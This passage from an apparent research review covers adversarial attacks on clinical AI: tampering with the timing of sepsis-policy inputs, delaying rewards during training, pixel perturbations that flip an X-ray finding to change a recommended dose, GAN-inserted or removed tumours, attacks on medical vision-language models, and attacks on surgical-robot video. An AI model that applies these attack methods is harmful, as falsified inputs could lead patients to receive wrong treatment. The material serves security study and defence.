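If the policy receives its inputs at noon, a blood pressure reading from 08:30 has an input delay of three and a half hours, and one from 11:55 has a delay of five minutes. An attacker who can edit the stored record can use the whole delay, and at 11:59 could change all of the morning's readings together, knowing nearly every other value the policy will receive. An attacker who can only intercept the signal from the monitor has to alter each reading as it passes, before the later ones are taken.

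The dose duration in the table is partly a modelling convenience. Nurses adjust a norepinephrine infusion whenever the patient's blood pressure drifts from its target. If false data led the policy to recommend against norepinephrine at noon, the mistake might last only until somebody checked the bedside monitor. The policy's recommendation would not change until 16:00, however, and an attacker who wanted to keep the drug from the patient all day would have to falsify the data in every four-hour window while the patient's real blood pressure got worse.

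### How long hospital data wait

Besides the wait for the end of a time step, the input delay includes the time it takes for data to reach the model. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* describes a live system that predicts how long operations will last, and data reached it about three minutes after staff had entered them. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) describes a model that received data once a day, from records extracted at midnight and made available at 8 a.m. An attacker with access to that extract would have all night to alter it. But a sepsis policy that received its data eight hours late would be of little use to a patient in shock, even without an attack.

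The rest of the delay comes from how people keep records. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the example of a nurse who enters an observation at 10:13 but records its time as 08:20, an estimate of when the visit took place. In another, a nurse finishes a task at 09:12 and records it at 11:31, but the software assigns it the planned time of 08:00. Backdated entries are therefore normal in genuine records. A false backdated entry would not stand out, and a rule that rejected all backdated entries would probably discard a lot of real data.

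The recorded treatment delay can also be wrong. In *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, a nurse explains that a doctor may agree to 8 units of insulin while the written order still says 6. The nurse may give the larger dose before the doctor updates the order, but the times in the record will still look perfect.

Laboratory results add another delay, because the record may date a result to when staff took the sample, even though the value arrives later. *MILM* (2026), a paper on using language models to analyse irregular hospital data, found that about 3.3% of laboratory measurements, or 2.7 per patient, were still pending when its model made a prediction 24 hours into an intensive care stay. These were mostly from the end of the 24 hours, when measurements tend to be most informative. A researcher who sorts old records by sample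 time will therefore train a policy on some results that it wouldn't yet have in live use.

An attacker might exploit this by delaying a correct result instead of altering it. Suppose the man's lactate rises from 2 to 4 mmol/L, and the new result reaches the database at 12:05 instead of 11:55. A policy that carries old results forward would use the 2 at noon and wouldn't use the 4 until 16:00. A check for implausible values couldn't catch the delay, because both values are genuine.

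Nobody seems to have tested an attack that delays results on a sepsis policy. *Event Prediction Model Considering Time and Input Error Using Electronic Medical Records* comes closest. It simulated late data and wrong data separately for models that predict events such as sepsis and death in intensive care. The models were about equally robust to late data, but only one was robust to wrong data. The study did not simulate an attacker, who would choose which result to delay.

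### How grouping changes the effect of a false reading

The man's hourly pressure readings were 64, 60, 56 and 52 mm Hg. The table shows how four common summaries of these readings change if an attacker raises or lowers only the last one by 20 mm Hg.

| Summary | True readings | Last reading raised to 72 | Last reading lowered to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58 | 63 | 53 |
| Minimum | 52 | 56 | 32 |
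| Maximum | 64 | 72 | 64 |
| Last value | 52 | 72 | 32 |

The mean moves by 5 mm Hg both times, and the last value by the full 20. The minimum also falls by the full 20 when the attacker lowers the reading, but it rises by only 4 when the attacker raises it, because the 56 from an hour earlier then becomes the lowest value. If a policy used the minimum, an attacker could easily make a stable patient appear to be in shock, but would have to alter several readings to hide real shock. If it used the mean, one false reading of 80 would bring this man's average up to the 65 mm Hg target, though a nurse might well question a jump from 56 to 80.

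The timing of a false reading matters only for some ways of summarizing the readings. A false value at 09:00 affects a four-hour mean as much as one at 11:59 in the same window. If the policy uses the last value instead, any later reading replaces the false one, so the attacker has to act just before the policy reads the data.

Sun and Tang summarize the treatments in each window by adding up the fluid a patient received and taking the maximum vasopressor dose. Their policy's input includes past treatments, so a single false entry of 0.5 µg/kg/min would make the man appear to have received the highest of five vasopressor levels. A false entry of 100 mL of fluid would add only 100 mL to the total.

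Averaging protects a patient only if there are several readings to average. *Data Stream and Hospital-Level Variation in Intensive Care Unit Vital-Sign Record Density* found that 8 of 68 American hospitals had a median of fewer than 12 nurse-charted heart rates per stay, and that the three lowest had a median of 3. Most likely, those hospitals supplied only part of their nursing data to the database, and their nurses measured more often than the records show. But a policy that receives such partial data may get only one reading in a window, and the mean is then just that reading.

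Shorter time steps also remove the averaging. If the policy worked in one-hour steps, the false 72 would raise the input by 20 mm Hg for one hour instead of 5 mm Hg for four. The error multiplied by its duration is the same, but the effect on treatment may differ. A shift of 5 could leave the recommended dose unchanged for all four hours, while a shift of 20 would be much more likely to change the dose for one hour.

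### What each side gains from the delay

Extra computing time can help a black-box attacker a lot, though it does little for a white-box attacker. The search in the Atari experiments used up to 400 queries per attacked frame. An Atari console shows 60 frames a second, so an attacker would have about 17 milliseconds to make all those queries against a game running in real time. A four-hour window would allow 36 seconds per query. An attacker who waited until 11:00 to see most of the window's data would still have 9 seconds per query.

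A delay also lets the attacker watch the patient and choose when to act, but there are far fewer moments to choose from than in a game. Qu and colleagues stressed that they needed to attack only about 1% of frames in Breakout. A patient in the AI Clinician's training data has about 14 time steps, so attacking even one means attacking about 7%. An attack on a medical policy can't be as sparse, although a single dose can matter much more than a single frame.

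The delay also gives a nurse who doubts a number time to repeat the measurement. At the next time step, accurate data may correct the advice, depending on the policy's design. A false pressure reading would usually stop affecting the AI Clinician's advice at 16:00. Sun and Tang instead use a recurrent neural network, which summarises everything recorded since the start of the patient's data, so a false reading could still affect the summary after its own window had ended. They did not test how long this effect could last. Later advice, even if correct, can't reverse everything that happened in the meantime, such as four hours of poor blood flow to the kidneys.

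Delay seems to matter most for a black-box attacker who can already edit records. An attack doesn't require a delay, since a white-box attacker who controls the data feed could alter readings as they arrive, even if the policy acted on them within a second.

### Five-day steps and six-month steps in HIV care

In Ernst and colleagues' HIV simulator, the policy reads the patient's current values and the drugs start at once. Only the five-day dose duration resembles a delay in real care. Experiments in this simulator therefore can't show whether a delay between measurement and treatment helps an attacker. Lobo and colleagues' attack on stored records didn't depend on such a delay.

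Real HIV care moves much more slowly. Parbhoo and colleagues used six-month steps, each about as long as 36 simulator steps or 1,100 four-hour sepsis steps. A blood sample has to go to a laboratory, and the result may stay in the record until the patient's next appointment. An input delay of days or weeks is plausible, and any of the attacks described so far would need less time than that.

The doctor also has more time, and can repeat a surprising viral load test before changing the drugs. A false result that seems normal is more dangerous. If a patient's virus has started to multiply again but an attacker changes the result to "undetectable", the doctor would have no reason to repeat the test, and the patient could stay on failing drugs for another six months. The virus may become resistant in that time, and the resistance would remain even if the next test were accurate.

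Each dose of a long-acting drug lasts even longer. A patient can stop taking the wrong pills the day someone finds the error, but a lenacapavir injection lasts six months and cannot be undone.

### Sepsis policies with different time steps

Researchers have studied accidental timing errors much more than deliberate ones. Sun and Tang, and Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how much a policy depends on the way researchers divide time, but neither study included an attacker.

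Sun and Tang trained sepsis policies with time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. They scaled the fluid levels to the step length so that a given level meant the same hourly rate in each version. A one-hour policy makes eight decisions for each one that an eight-hour policy makes, so to compare the policies fairly, they translated each policy's actions to the other step lengths and evaluated every policy on all four versions of the test data.

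The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, without discounting in the evaluation, so a score can be read as a percentage of patients surviving. The doctors' own score was 94.09. With the more stable of two training methods, evaluation on one-hour data gave these results:

| Time step used in training | Estimated score | 95% confidence interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5–97.9 | 48 |
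| 2 hours | 96.3 | 94.1–98.0 | 47 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 94.0–99.4 | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.6–96.4 | 50 |

The effective sample size is roughly the number of patients whose records determine the estimate after weighting. The test set held about 2,750 stays, but each of these scores depends on the equivalent of 50 patients or fewer. The four-hour policy has the highest score and the smallest effective sample. On four-hour data, the four policies scored almost the same, from 94.4 to 94.9.

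Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall. Because the confidence intervals overlap so much, this is weak evidence that shorter steps are better for patients. The ranking also changed with the other training method, where the eight-hour policy scored highest on two-hour data (96.9, with an effective sample size of about 2).

But the results also give no clear reason to prefer four-hour steps, which most sepsis researchers have inherited from the AI Clinician. A hospital worried about tampering could choose one-hour steps, which would cut the longest wait for a step to end from four hours to one. But it would lose the protection of averaging, and the smaller action gaps might make some recommendations easier to change.

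### Observations and treatments in the wrong order

Grouping data into time steps can also mix up cause and effect. Suppose the man's pressure is 52 mm Hg at 08:00, a doctor starts norepinephrine at 08:15, and the next three readings are 66, 67 and 67. The average for the window is 63. If researchers pair that average with the treatment from the same window, the doctor appears to have started norepinephrine when the man's pressure was 63, although it was 52 before the drug raised it. A policy trained on such data learns from information that doctors did not have when they made their decisions.

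Sun and Tang avoid this by pairing each window's observations with the treatment in the next window, a convention they take from *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on misaligned timing in offline RL. But the norepinephrine the man received at 08:15 then appears to be a response to his blood pressure between 04:00 and 08:00, when he may have been stable. The reading of 52 that prompted the treatment appears to come after it, as if the drug had lowered his pressure.

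Frost and colleagues measured how often this reversal happens in MIMIC-IV data from 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. They looked for cases in which staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading or lowered it after a low one. Grouping the data into time windows reversed the apparent order of the reading and the rate change in more than 70% of these cases, and longer windows reversed more of them.

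Short response times explain the size of that figure. Staff typically responded to high glucose within 14 minutes and to low glucose within 8 minutes. Two events 14 minutes apart fall within the same one-hour window about 77% of the time and the same four-hour window about 94% of the time.

Averaging dilutes an attacker's false readings, but it also hid many real readings that were dangerous. For example, a glucose of 3 mmol/L followed by one of 11 averages 7, which is normal, although the patient's glucose was first too low and then too high.

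To test whether this harms patients, Frost and colleagues used a diabetes simulator that American regulators accept as a substitute for some animal testing. They modified it to vary the time between insulin decisions at random from ten minutes to two hours. A competent but imperfect policy treated the virtual patients, and three offline algorithms then learned from its records. One version of the records kept the original timing, while others grouped the data into two-hour or four-hour windows or treated every ten minutes as a separate decision.

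In the simulator, the policies trained on four-hour windows all did worse than the original policy that had generated the data, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. Off-policy evaluation on the grouped records predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the original policy's, but in the simulator the trained policies at best matched it.

The policies trained on ten-minute decisions had a different weakness. They had learned to dose insulin with frequent chances to adjust it. Frost and colleagues suggest that such a policy can do harm when a dose runs for longer than it did in training, even if all the input data are correct.

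These results may exaggerate the problem for sepsis. The simulator gives the policy only a few inputs, and its decision times are random, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient deteriorates. The warning about evaluation is still serious, because of the 50 offline RL studies in healthcare that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had regrouped their data into time windows and 45 had judged the result using only old records. The problem also affects any test of an attack. If a researcher uses four-hour windows to estimate a sepsis policy's value before and after tampering, the apparent damage could be too large or too small.

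Some algorithms can keep the original timing. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, adapted three methods to decisions at irregular intervals. In test environments with variable timing, only the adapted versions learned the best policy, and the team got similar results on real records of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Frost and colleagues used the same approach, in which the learning target becomes

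$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s')$$

where Δt is the time until the next decision and r is the reward collected along the way. They set γ to 0.99 for every ten minutes, so the value of the next state counts for 0.94 if the next decision comes after an hour and 0.89 if it comes after two.

A sepsis policy of this kind could read the data whenever a doctor was about to make a decision. An attacker could no longer plan around a fixed reading at noon, and the data would often be fresher. But the policy would also receive individual readings, so the false 72 would reach it undiluted.

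### Attacks that delay rewards during training

*Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) tests a deliberate attack on timing, but during training and in two Atari games, Pong and Breakout. The attacker controls the scheduler, the software that decides the order in which a computer runs its tasks. They can read the computer's memory and delay a reward by up to eight time steps, but can't change the reward's value. The policy then learns from genuine rewards attached to the wrong actions.

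The attack almost completely prevented learning. The policy's score was close to −21 in Pong, which means losing nearly every point, and close to zero in Breakout. Releasing the stored rewards in random order worked about as well as a trained attack, and raising the maximum delay from 8 steps to 16 made little difference. In a harder version, the attacker tried to teach the policy to stand still when it should have moved, and the designed attacks succeeded much more often than random ones.

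A secure time stamp on every reward would let the learner reject any that arrive out of order, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who keeps the order and only postpones or drops rewards. When Sarkar and colleagues tested this attack, the score in Pong was still about −20. Knowing the order of the rewards doesn't help the learner enough if it can't tell which action produced each one.

The network they attacked has the same "double" and "dueling" features as Raghu and colleagues' sepsis policy, but a sepsis policy learns from stored records. The nearest medical equivalent of their attack would therefore be data poisoning that falsifies the times in those records.

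Under Raghu and colleagues' reward, if a patient's lactate falls from 4 to 3 mmol/L after a dose of fluid, the lactate term credits the fluid with about 1.52. If someone moves the lactate result one step later, the credit goes to whatever treatment came next. The AI Clinician would be less exposed to this, because its only reward comes at the end of a patient's trajectory. Nobody appears to have tested this on either system. A nurse who honestly enters a result late could misplace the credit in the same way.

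Delayed rewards could also harm a policy already in use if a hospital kept training it on new patients. When Sarkar and colleagues took networks that already played well and continued training them with delayed rewards, their scores collapsed.

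## Perturbed medical images

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu and colleagues expected healthcare to adopt "end-to-end" vision systems, in which one network takes in an image and chooses a treatment. A hospital could also connect scans to a treatment policy less directly, and the connection affects what an attacker would have to change.

### How a scan could reach a treatment policy

There are at least three possible designs:

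- **End-to-end policy.** The policy receives the pixels themselves, along with numbers such as blood pressure. A white-box attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the choice of treatment.
- **Separate image model.** One program turns the scan into a finding, such as an 80% probability of fluid in the lungs, and the policy receives that number as if it were a laboratory result. The attacker only has to mislead the image model.
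- **Written report.** A radiologist describes the scan and the policy reads the text. A change too small for a person to see wouldn't affect what the radiologist writes, so the attacker would have to alter the scan more heavily or tamper with the report.

For sepsis, a separate image model would be the easiest to add because the existing policies already take numbers as input. Staff could also check its output against the image. A doctor who sees "no lung fluid" beside an X-ray of cloudy lungs has a reason to distrust the advice, whereas an end-to-end policy might display only a dose.

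If a hospital used AI to draft its radiology reports, the written reports would lose much of their protection, because an invisible change to an image could alter the text.

### A perturbed chest X-ray for the man with pneumonia

Suppose the man with pneumonia has already received several litres of fluid, and his latest chest X-ray shows that some has collected in his lungs. An image model correctly puts the probability of lung fluid at 80%, and the policy uses this as the probability that more fluid will harm him.

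In the earlier example, stabilising him was worth 0.9, a build-up of lung fluid was worth 0.4, and norepinephrine had a Q-value of about 0.68. If p is the image model's estimate, the Q-value of more fluid is

$$Q_{\text{fluid}} = 0.99 \times \left[0.9\,(1-p) + 0.4\,p\right]$$

With p at 80%, this is about 0.50, so the policy recommends norepinephrine. Fluid scores higher only if p falls below 42%.

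Now suppose that the X-ray measures 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for such models, which makes 50,176 pixels. The image model adds up the evidence from all of them into a score z and converts it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A probability of 80% corresponds to a z of about 1.39. Changing one pixel by one of its 256 brightness levels might move z by 0.00007. But an attacker who changes every pixel by one level, each in the direction that lowers z, can lower it by about 3.5, which drops the estimated probability to 11%. Random changes of the same size would typically move the estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point.

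| | Unaltered X-ray | Perturbed X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of lung fluid | 80% | 11% |
| Q-value of more fluid | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Q-value of norepinephrine | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Recommended treatment | Norepinephrine | More fluid |
| Actual value of that treatment | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The wrong treatment lowers the man's expected outcome by almost 0.2, compared with 0.04 when the attacker swapped two nearly equal treatments. Small changes to vital signs tend to cause only the less harmful swaps. An image model can remove this protection by turning an invisible change in the pixels into a large change in a number the policy uses. This seems to be the best reason to think images would make treatment policies easier to attack.

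The example leaves out several things that would help the patient. His oxygen level and breathing rate would still suggest fluid in the lungs, and a policy that gave them enough weight might not change its advice. A clinician who looked at the X-ray would still see the fluid.

Patients have X-rays much less often than blood pressure readings. If a patient had one X-ray a day and the policy carried the result forward, a false estimate from that X-ray could affect six decisions, one every four hours.

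### Treatment policies that use images today

No published sepsis policy seems to take a scan as direct input. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) describes one of the newest systems, in which a large language model chooses the treatment. The patient state still consists of demographic details, physiological measurements, laboratory values and past treatment, and the model chooses from the same kind of 25-dose grid as the AI Clinician.

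Scans do reach some recent policies as text. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, trained a sepsis policy that reads radiology reports, microbiology reports and nursing notes as well as the usual numbers. They estimated its value on a scale where survival earns +1 and death −1. On MIMIC-III, the doctors' treatment scored 0.528, and the new policy scored as follows:

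| Input to the policy | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Numbers only | 0.574 |
| Numbers, radiology and microbiology reports | 0.596 |
| Numbers and nursing notes | 0.624 |
| Numbers and all three kinds of text | 0.679 |

Radiology and microbiology reports together added only 0.022 to the policy's estimated value, so scans seem to contribute little on average. A scan could still determine a particular patient's treatment, for example when an X-ray is the clearest sign of fluid overload. All these values come from off-policy evaluation and are subject to its usual weaknesses.

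A false finding in a written record can persist because clinicians often copy old text into new notes. In *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite a study of about 2.3 million hospital notes in which 42% involved copying and pasting. They trained a policy for ventilator settings that separates new sentences from sentences that already appeared in earlier notes. Such a policy could avoid treating the fourth mention of "lungs clear" as new evidence, but it couldn't detect that the original finding was false. Weng and colleagues also describe MORE-CLEAR, an earlier sepsis policy that uses clinical notes.

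Researchers have used images more directly in other areas of medicine. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) applied RL to a field where doctors rely heavily on photographs. *Advancing Precision Oncology Through Modeling of Longitudinal and Multimodal Data* (2025), a review of cancer research, cites several studies that used RL on series of scans and clinical data to improve treatment or screening. The survey by Perera and colleagues lists another study that combines clinical and image data for treatment decisions.

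Qu and colleagues' forecast is therefore starting to come true in some fields, though apparently not yet in sepsis. It is less relevant to HIV, because doctors choose and monitor HIV drugs mainly with blood tests.

### Attacks on medical image classifiers

Researchers have often attacked image models without connecting them to a treatment policy. In an influential early study, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin photographs.

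The team used PGD to make changes too small for a person to notice. They also tested visible patches, which cover part of the image with a pattern designed to mislead the classifier. As a control, they pasted in patches from ordinary images that the classifier strongly associated with the wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
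|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Designed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Designed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

In the white-box test with invisible changes, the misled models' average confidence was 100%, higher than on unaltered images. A treatment policy that used image findings only when the image model's confidence was high would therefore have had no protection from this attack.

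The black-box attacker had a large advantage because the team developed these attacks on a separate model with the same architecture as the target. Finlayson and colleagues argue that this is realistic in medicine, where most successful image models are adapted from a few public networks. Hospitals also take scans with standard positioning and exposure, so an attack doesn't have to work under changing light or from different angles, as it would against a self-driving car.

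Most of the attackers they imagined wanted money, like a doctor who alters an image so that an insurer's software approves unnecessary surgery. Such a doctor has a motive and access to the image, both of which are less obvious in an attack on a septic patient.

### Why medical images may be easier to attack

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested the same three tasks to find out how small a successful attack could be. When PGD could change each pixel by at most one brightness level, as in the lung-fluid example, it reduced accuracy on chest X-rays from 94% to zero. With a limit of 0.3 levels, accuracy was still below 1%, though saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase a change that small.

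Ma and colleagues compare this with everyday photographs, where they say targeted attacks often need more than eight levels. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer, possibly out of a thousand, while their medical attacks only had to produce any wrong answer, and most of their models had only two possible answers. Their other results suggest that medical models can be unusually sensitive, but probably not by a factor of eight.

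They offer two explanations. The first is that medical images can contain fine biological texture across large areas, so a model may react to many regions unrelated to the disease. The second, which they consider more important, is that researchers often apply very large networks designed for everyday photographs to simpler medical tasks. The output of such a network can change very steeply as the pixels change. If this is right, much of the weakness comes from the choice of model, and developers could reduce it by choosing or training models differently.

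The attacks were easier when there were more possible diagnoses. When Ma and colleagues used FGSM with a budget of 0.3 levels, accuracy on chest X-rays was 16% with two possible diagnoses, 10% with three and 3% with four.

Ma and colleagues also found that detectors using the network's internal signals, rather than the pixels, could identify the altered images very well. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Two kinds of detector scored above 98% against every attack on all three tasks. A detector trained only on FGSM also detected the three other attacks. They report that such detectors often score below 80% against some attacks on everyday photographs.

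They think detection is easier in medicine because the attack moves the network's attention from the diseased area to parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis, and the network's internal signals then look unlike those of any normal scan.

It is encouraging that these attacks were easy to detect, but they were designed to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool both, and Ma and colleagues note that new attacks have generally defeated earlier defences, at least in part.

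### Adding or removing a tumour

An attacker can also change what the scan shows. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, used AI to add lung cancers to CT scans and remove real ones. They trained two competing neural networks, one to produce realistic images and the other to spot fakes. The trained system replaces a block of the scan with generated tissue that fits its surroundings. The change within the block is large, but the block is tiny compared with the whole scan, which can contain more than 157 million points.

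The team asked three radiologists to diagnose 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. At first the radiologists didn't know about the tampering. The team then told them about it and tested them again.

| Alteration | Misdiagnosed before the warning | Misdiagnosed after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99% | 60% |
| Cancer removed | 94% | 87% |

The warning helped much more with added cancers than with removed ones, probably because a radiologist can examine a suspicious lump closely but doesn't know where to look in tissue that appears healthy. This matters for treatment policies because the lung-fluid attack also hides a sign of disease. Staff trained to look for fake findings might still miss a deleted one.

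Three radiologists are a small sample, and 70% of the scans were altered, which is far more than any hospital would expect to see. Radiologists would have even less reason for suspicion if altered scans were rare. The study also concerned lumps in the lungs, which are small and have fairly clear edges. It didn't test whether the method could convincingly remove lung fluid, which often spreads over a large area.

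The altered scans also misled a lung cancer screening model every time. The model may still have worked correctly, since its output matched what the altered scans showed. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) reserves the term "adversarial attack" for changes that preserve an image's meaning, such as whether it shows a healthy or a diseased patient, so these scans would not qualify. A more robust model could resist changes that preserve meaning, but it would still be wrong if someone had removed the disease from the scan.

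| | Invisible perturbation | Added or removed finding |
|---|---|---|
| What the scan shows a person | The true condition | A false condition |
| Could a radiologist correct the AI? | Yes, by looking at the scan | Only by suspecting the scan itself |
| Could it mislead a policy that reads a radiologist's report? | Not through the radiologist | Yes |
| Does it depend on knowing the image model? | Yes, or having a similar model | No |

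Liang and colleagues' sepsis policy could therefore be safe from invisible changes to a scan but still be vulnerable if an attacker removes a finding from it. The policy never receives the scan, but its input would include the false report that the radiologist wrote in good faith.

*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* considers invisible changes the more likely threat, because they are certain to look realistic and can't cause unexpected changes elsewhere in the image. This was a reasonable view in 2020, but image generation has improved much since then. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) criticises the usual tests because they measure an attack only by how much it changes the pixel values, and instead tests attacks that use a text-guided image generator. A hospital that checked its models only against small pixel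 changes could miss such attacks.

### Vision-language models

Many newer medical systems use vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. A hospital could use one to draft a radiology report or to supply a finding to a treatment policy.

These models give black-box attackers a new opportunity. Many convert the picture into numbers with an image encoder that resembles ones anyone can download, so an attacker doesn't have to train a substitute.

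In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and photographs of skin. The attack changes only parts of the background, not the diseased area, to draw the model's attention to the wrong place. They developed it on four public encoders and tested it on six vision-language models.

Another language model graded how far each attack had produced a wrong but believable diagnosis. Ghosh and colleagues combined this grade with a measure of how closely the altered image resembled the original, giving a score from 0 to 1:

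| Model | Type | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL | General, open | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | General, open | 0.63 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | Medical | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | General, closed | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General, closed | 0.41 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical, trained to reason | 0.34 |

In one example, a model reported a possible tumour on a brain scan but described the scan as normal after the attack. The scores aren't success rates, so 0.41 doesn't mean that 41% of the attacks on GPT-5 worked. Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and these results don't show how well the newer ones would resist.

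Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason are harder to mislead, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1 had low scores. This is plausible, but the six models differ in many other ways, including their encoders and how closely those encoders resemble the public ones.

The attack also needed much larger changes than those in Ma and colleagues' classifier tests, up to 16 brightness levels per pixel instead of one. When changes were limited to four levels, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.39 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.40 to 0.30 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The full attack perturbed both the image and the text. With only the image perturbed, the score on Qwen2.5-VL was 0.37, so someone who could alter a scan but not the accompanying text might do less damage.

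Radiologists might notice changes of this size. Ghosh and colleagues say that their attack can deceive human experts, but they had three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, rate how well the attack preserved image quality and how much it affected the diagnosis. These ratings are much weaker evidence about whether people would notice the changes than Mirsky and colleagues' test, in which radiologists had to make a diagnosis.

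Other studies report similar failures on chest X-rays. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that vision-language models made misdiagnoses in a case study of 100 images, divided evenly among healthy lungs, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and cloudy areas in the lung. *VSF-Med* (2025) describes an earlier study where a perturbation made a vision-language model overlook a collapsed lung. This result most resembles the lung-fluid example, because the model missed a dangerous condition that should have changed the patient's treatment.

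But none of these experiments had a policy choose a treatment based on the false finding. A wrong diagnosis might not change the treatment if the policy gives the image little weight or other measurements contradict the diagnosis.

### Surgical robots that act on images

The closest evidence on images leading directly to medical actions comes from surgery. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked policies that control a surgical robot from a camera image and the robot's joint positions. Surgeons already operate such robots by hand, sometimes from another city. Researchers hope learned policies could take over repetitive parts of an operation under a surgeon's supervision, but hospitals don't yet use the policies this way.

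These policies learned by imitating an experienced operator's recorded movements, not by RL. The operator performed each task 80 or 100 times. The difference probably matters little for this kind of attack, which targets a trained policy and exploits how its output depends on the image. It matters more for predicting the harm, because an RL policy estimates the value of different actions, whereas these policies only predict what the operator would have done.

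The attacker also had white-box access and could change the video before it reached the policy, but could not change the joint positions or the commands to the robot.

The team tested three kinds of policy on two tasks. In one, the robot had to pick up a piece of foam, standing in for dead tissue, and drop it in a container. In the other, it had to pass a needle through artificial tissue. The team ran 620 physical trials, ten for each combination of policy, task and attack.

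Jin and colleagues compared three ways of producing the perturbation:

- A **fixed pattern**, which the attacker calculates in advance and adds to every image.
- A **recalculated pattern**, which the attacker works out for each new image with PGD.
- A **lighting attack**, in which a separate trained network changes each image in a way that resembles a natural change in brightness or contrast.

The table shows the results when the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task. It combines the results for the three policies, so each success figure is out of 30 trials. The times cover all the attacks, including those with a different aim.

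| Video | Computing time per image | Foam task successes | Needle task successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 25 | 18 |
| Random noise | 0.1 ms | 23 | 17 |
| Fixed pattern | 0.1 ms | 11 | 6 |
| Recalculated pattern | 84 ms to 5.3 s | 0 | 0 |
| Lighting attack | 4 to 20 ms | 0 | 0 |

Jin and colleagues report that task success fell by an average of 61%, but their detailed results show that this means percentage points. The policies succeeded in about 72% of trials with unaltered video and about 11% under attack, a relative fall of roughly 85%.

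In the needle task, a slight change in direction could cause lasting damage by making the needle miss one side of the wound, hit the surface below or snap. In the foam task, the gripper often moved too far or failed to grasp the foam.

In other trials, the attacker tried to steer the robot in a chosen direction instead of just disrupting it. These attacks also made most of the trials fail, but they gave the attacker little precise control. Even the most effective one, the lighting attack, changed the chosen joint's movement by an average of only 2% to 5% per step in the foam task and less than 1% in the needle task. The recalculated pattern sometimes pushed the joint the wrong way. Small errors in the same direction can still add up over many steps, as they could with repeated doses of fluid.

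Computing time mattered here because the robot was moving. Recalculating the pattern took up to 5.3 seconds per image, which visibly slowed the video. An attacker targeting a sepsis policy's X-rays would have time to use a method that is too slow for surgery.

### Whether people or defences stopped the robot attacks

To measure how quickly people would notice an attack, the team showed recordings of the foam task to nine students from their laboratory who hadn't worked on the project. The students pressed a key when they saw the robot behave abnormally.

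| Attack | Average time before the keypress | Average distance off course |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 6.3 s | 11.7 mm |
| Recalculated pattern | 1.8 s | 12.1 mm |
| Lighting attack | 5.2 s | 43.4 mm |

The students noticed the recalculated pattern soonest because of the slow video. With the other attacks, they usually reacted only after the gripper had drifted away or missed the foam, so they were probably noticing the robot's mistakes rather than the altered image. A surgeon might recognise an unsafe movement sooner than a student, but the students knew to look for something abnormal and had no operation to perform.

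A clinician supervising a sepsis policy would have more time, but an error would be harder to notice. A robot arm that is 43 mm off course looks wrong at once, but another 500 mL of fluid can be a reasonable dose for many patients.

Jin and colleagues tested two defences on one of the policies in the foam task. The first was JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. The second was adversarial training, in which the policy also learns from attacked images. Each figure in the table is the number of successes in ten trials.

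| Video | No defence | JPEG compression | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9 | – | 3 |
| Fixed pattern | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Recalculated pattern | 0 | 3 | 2 |
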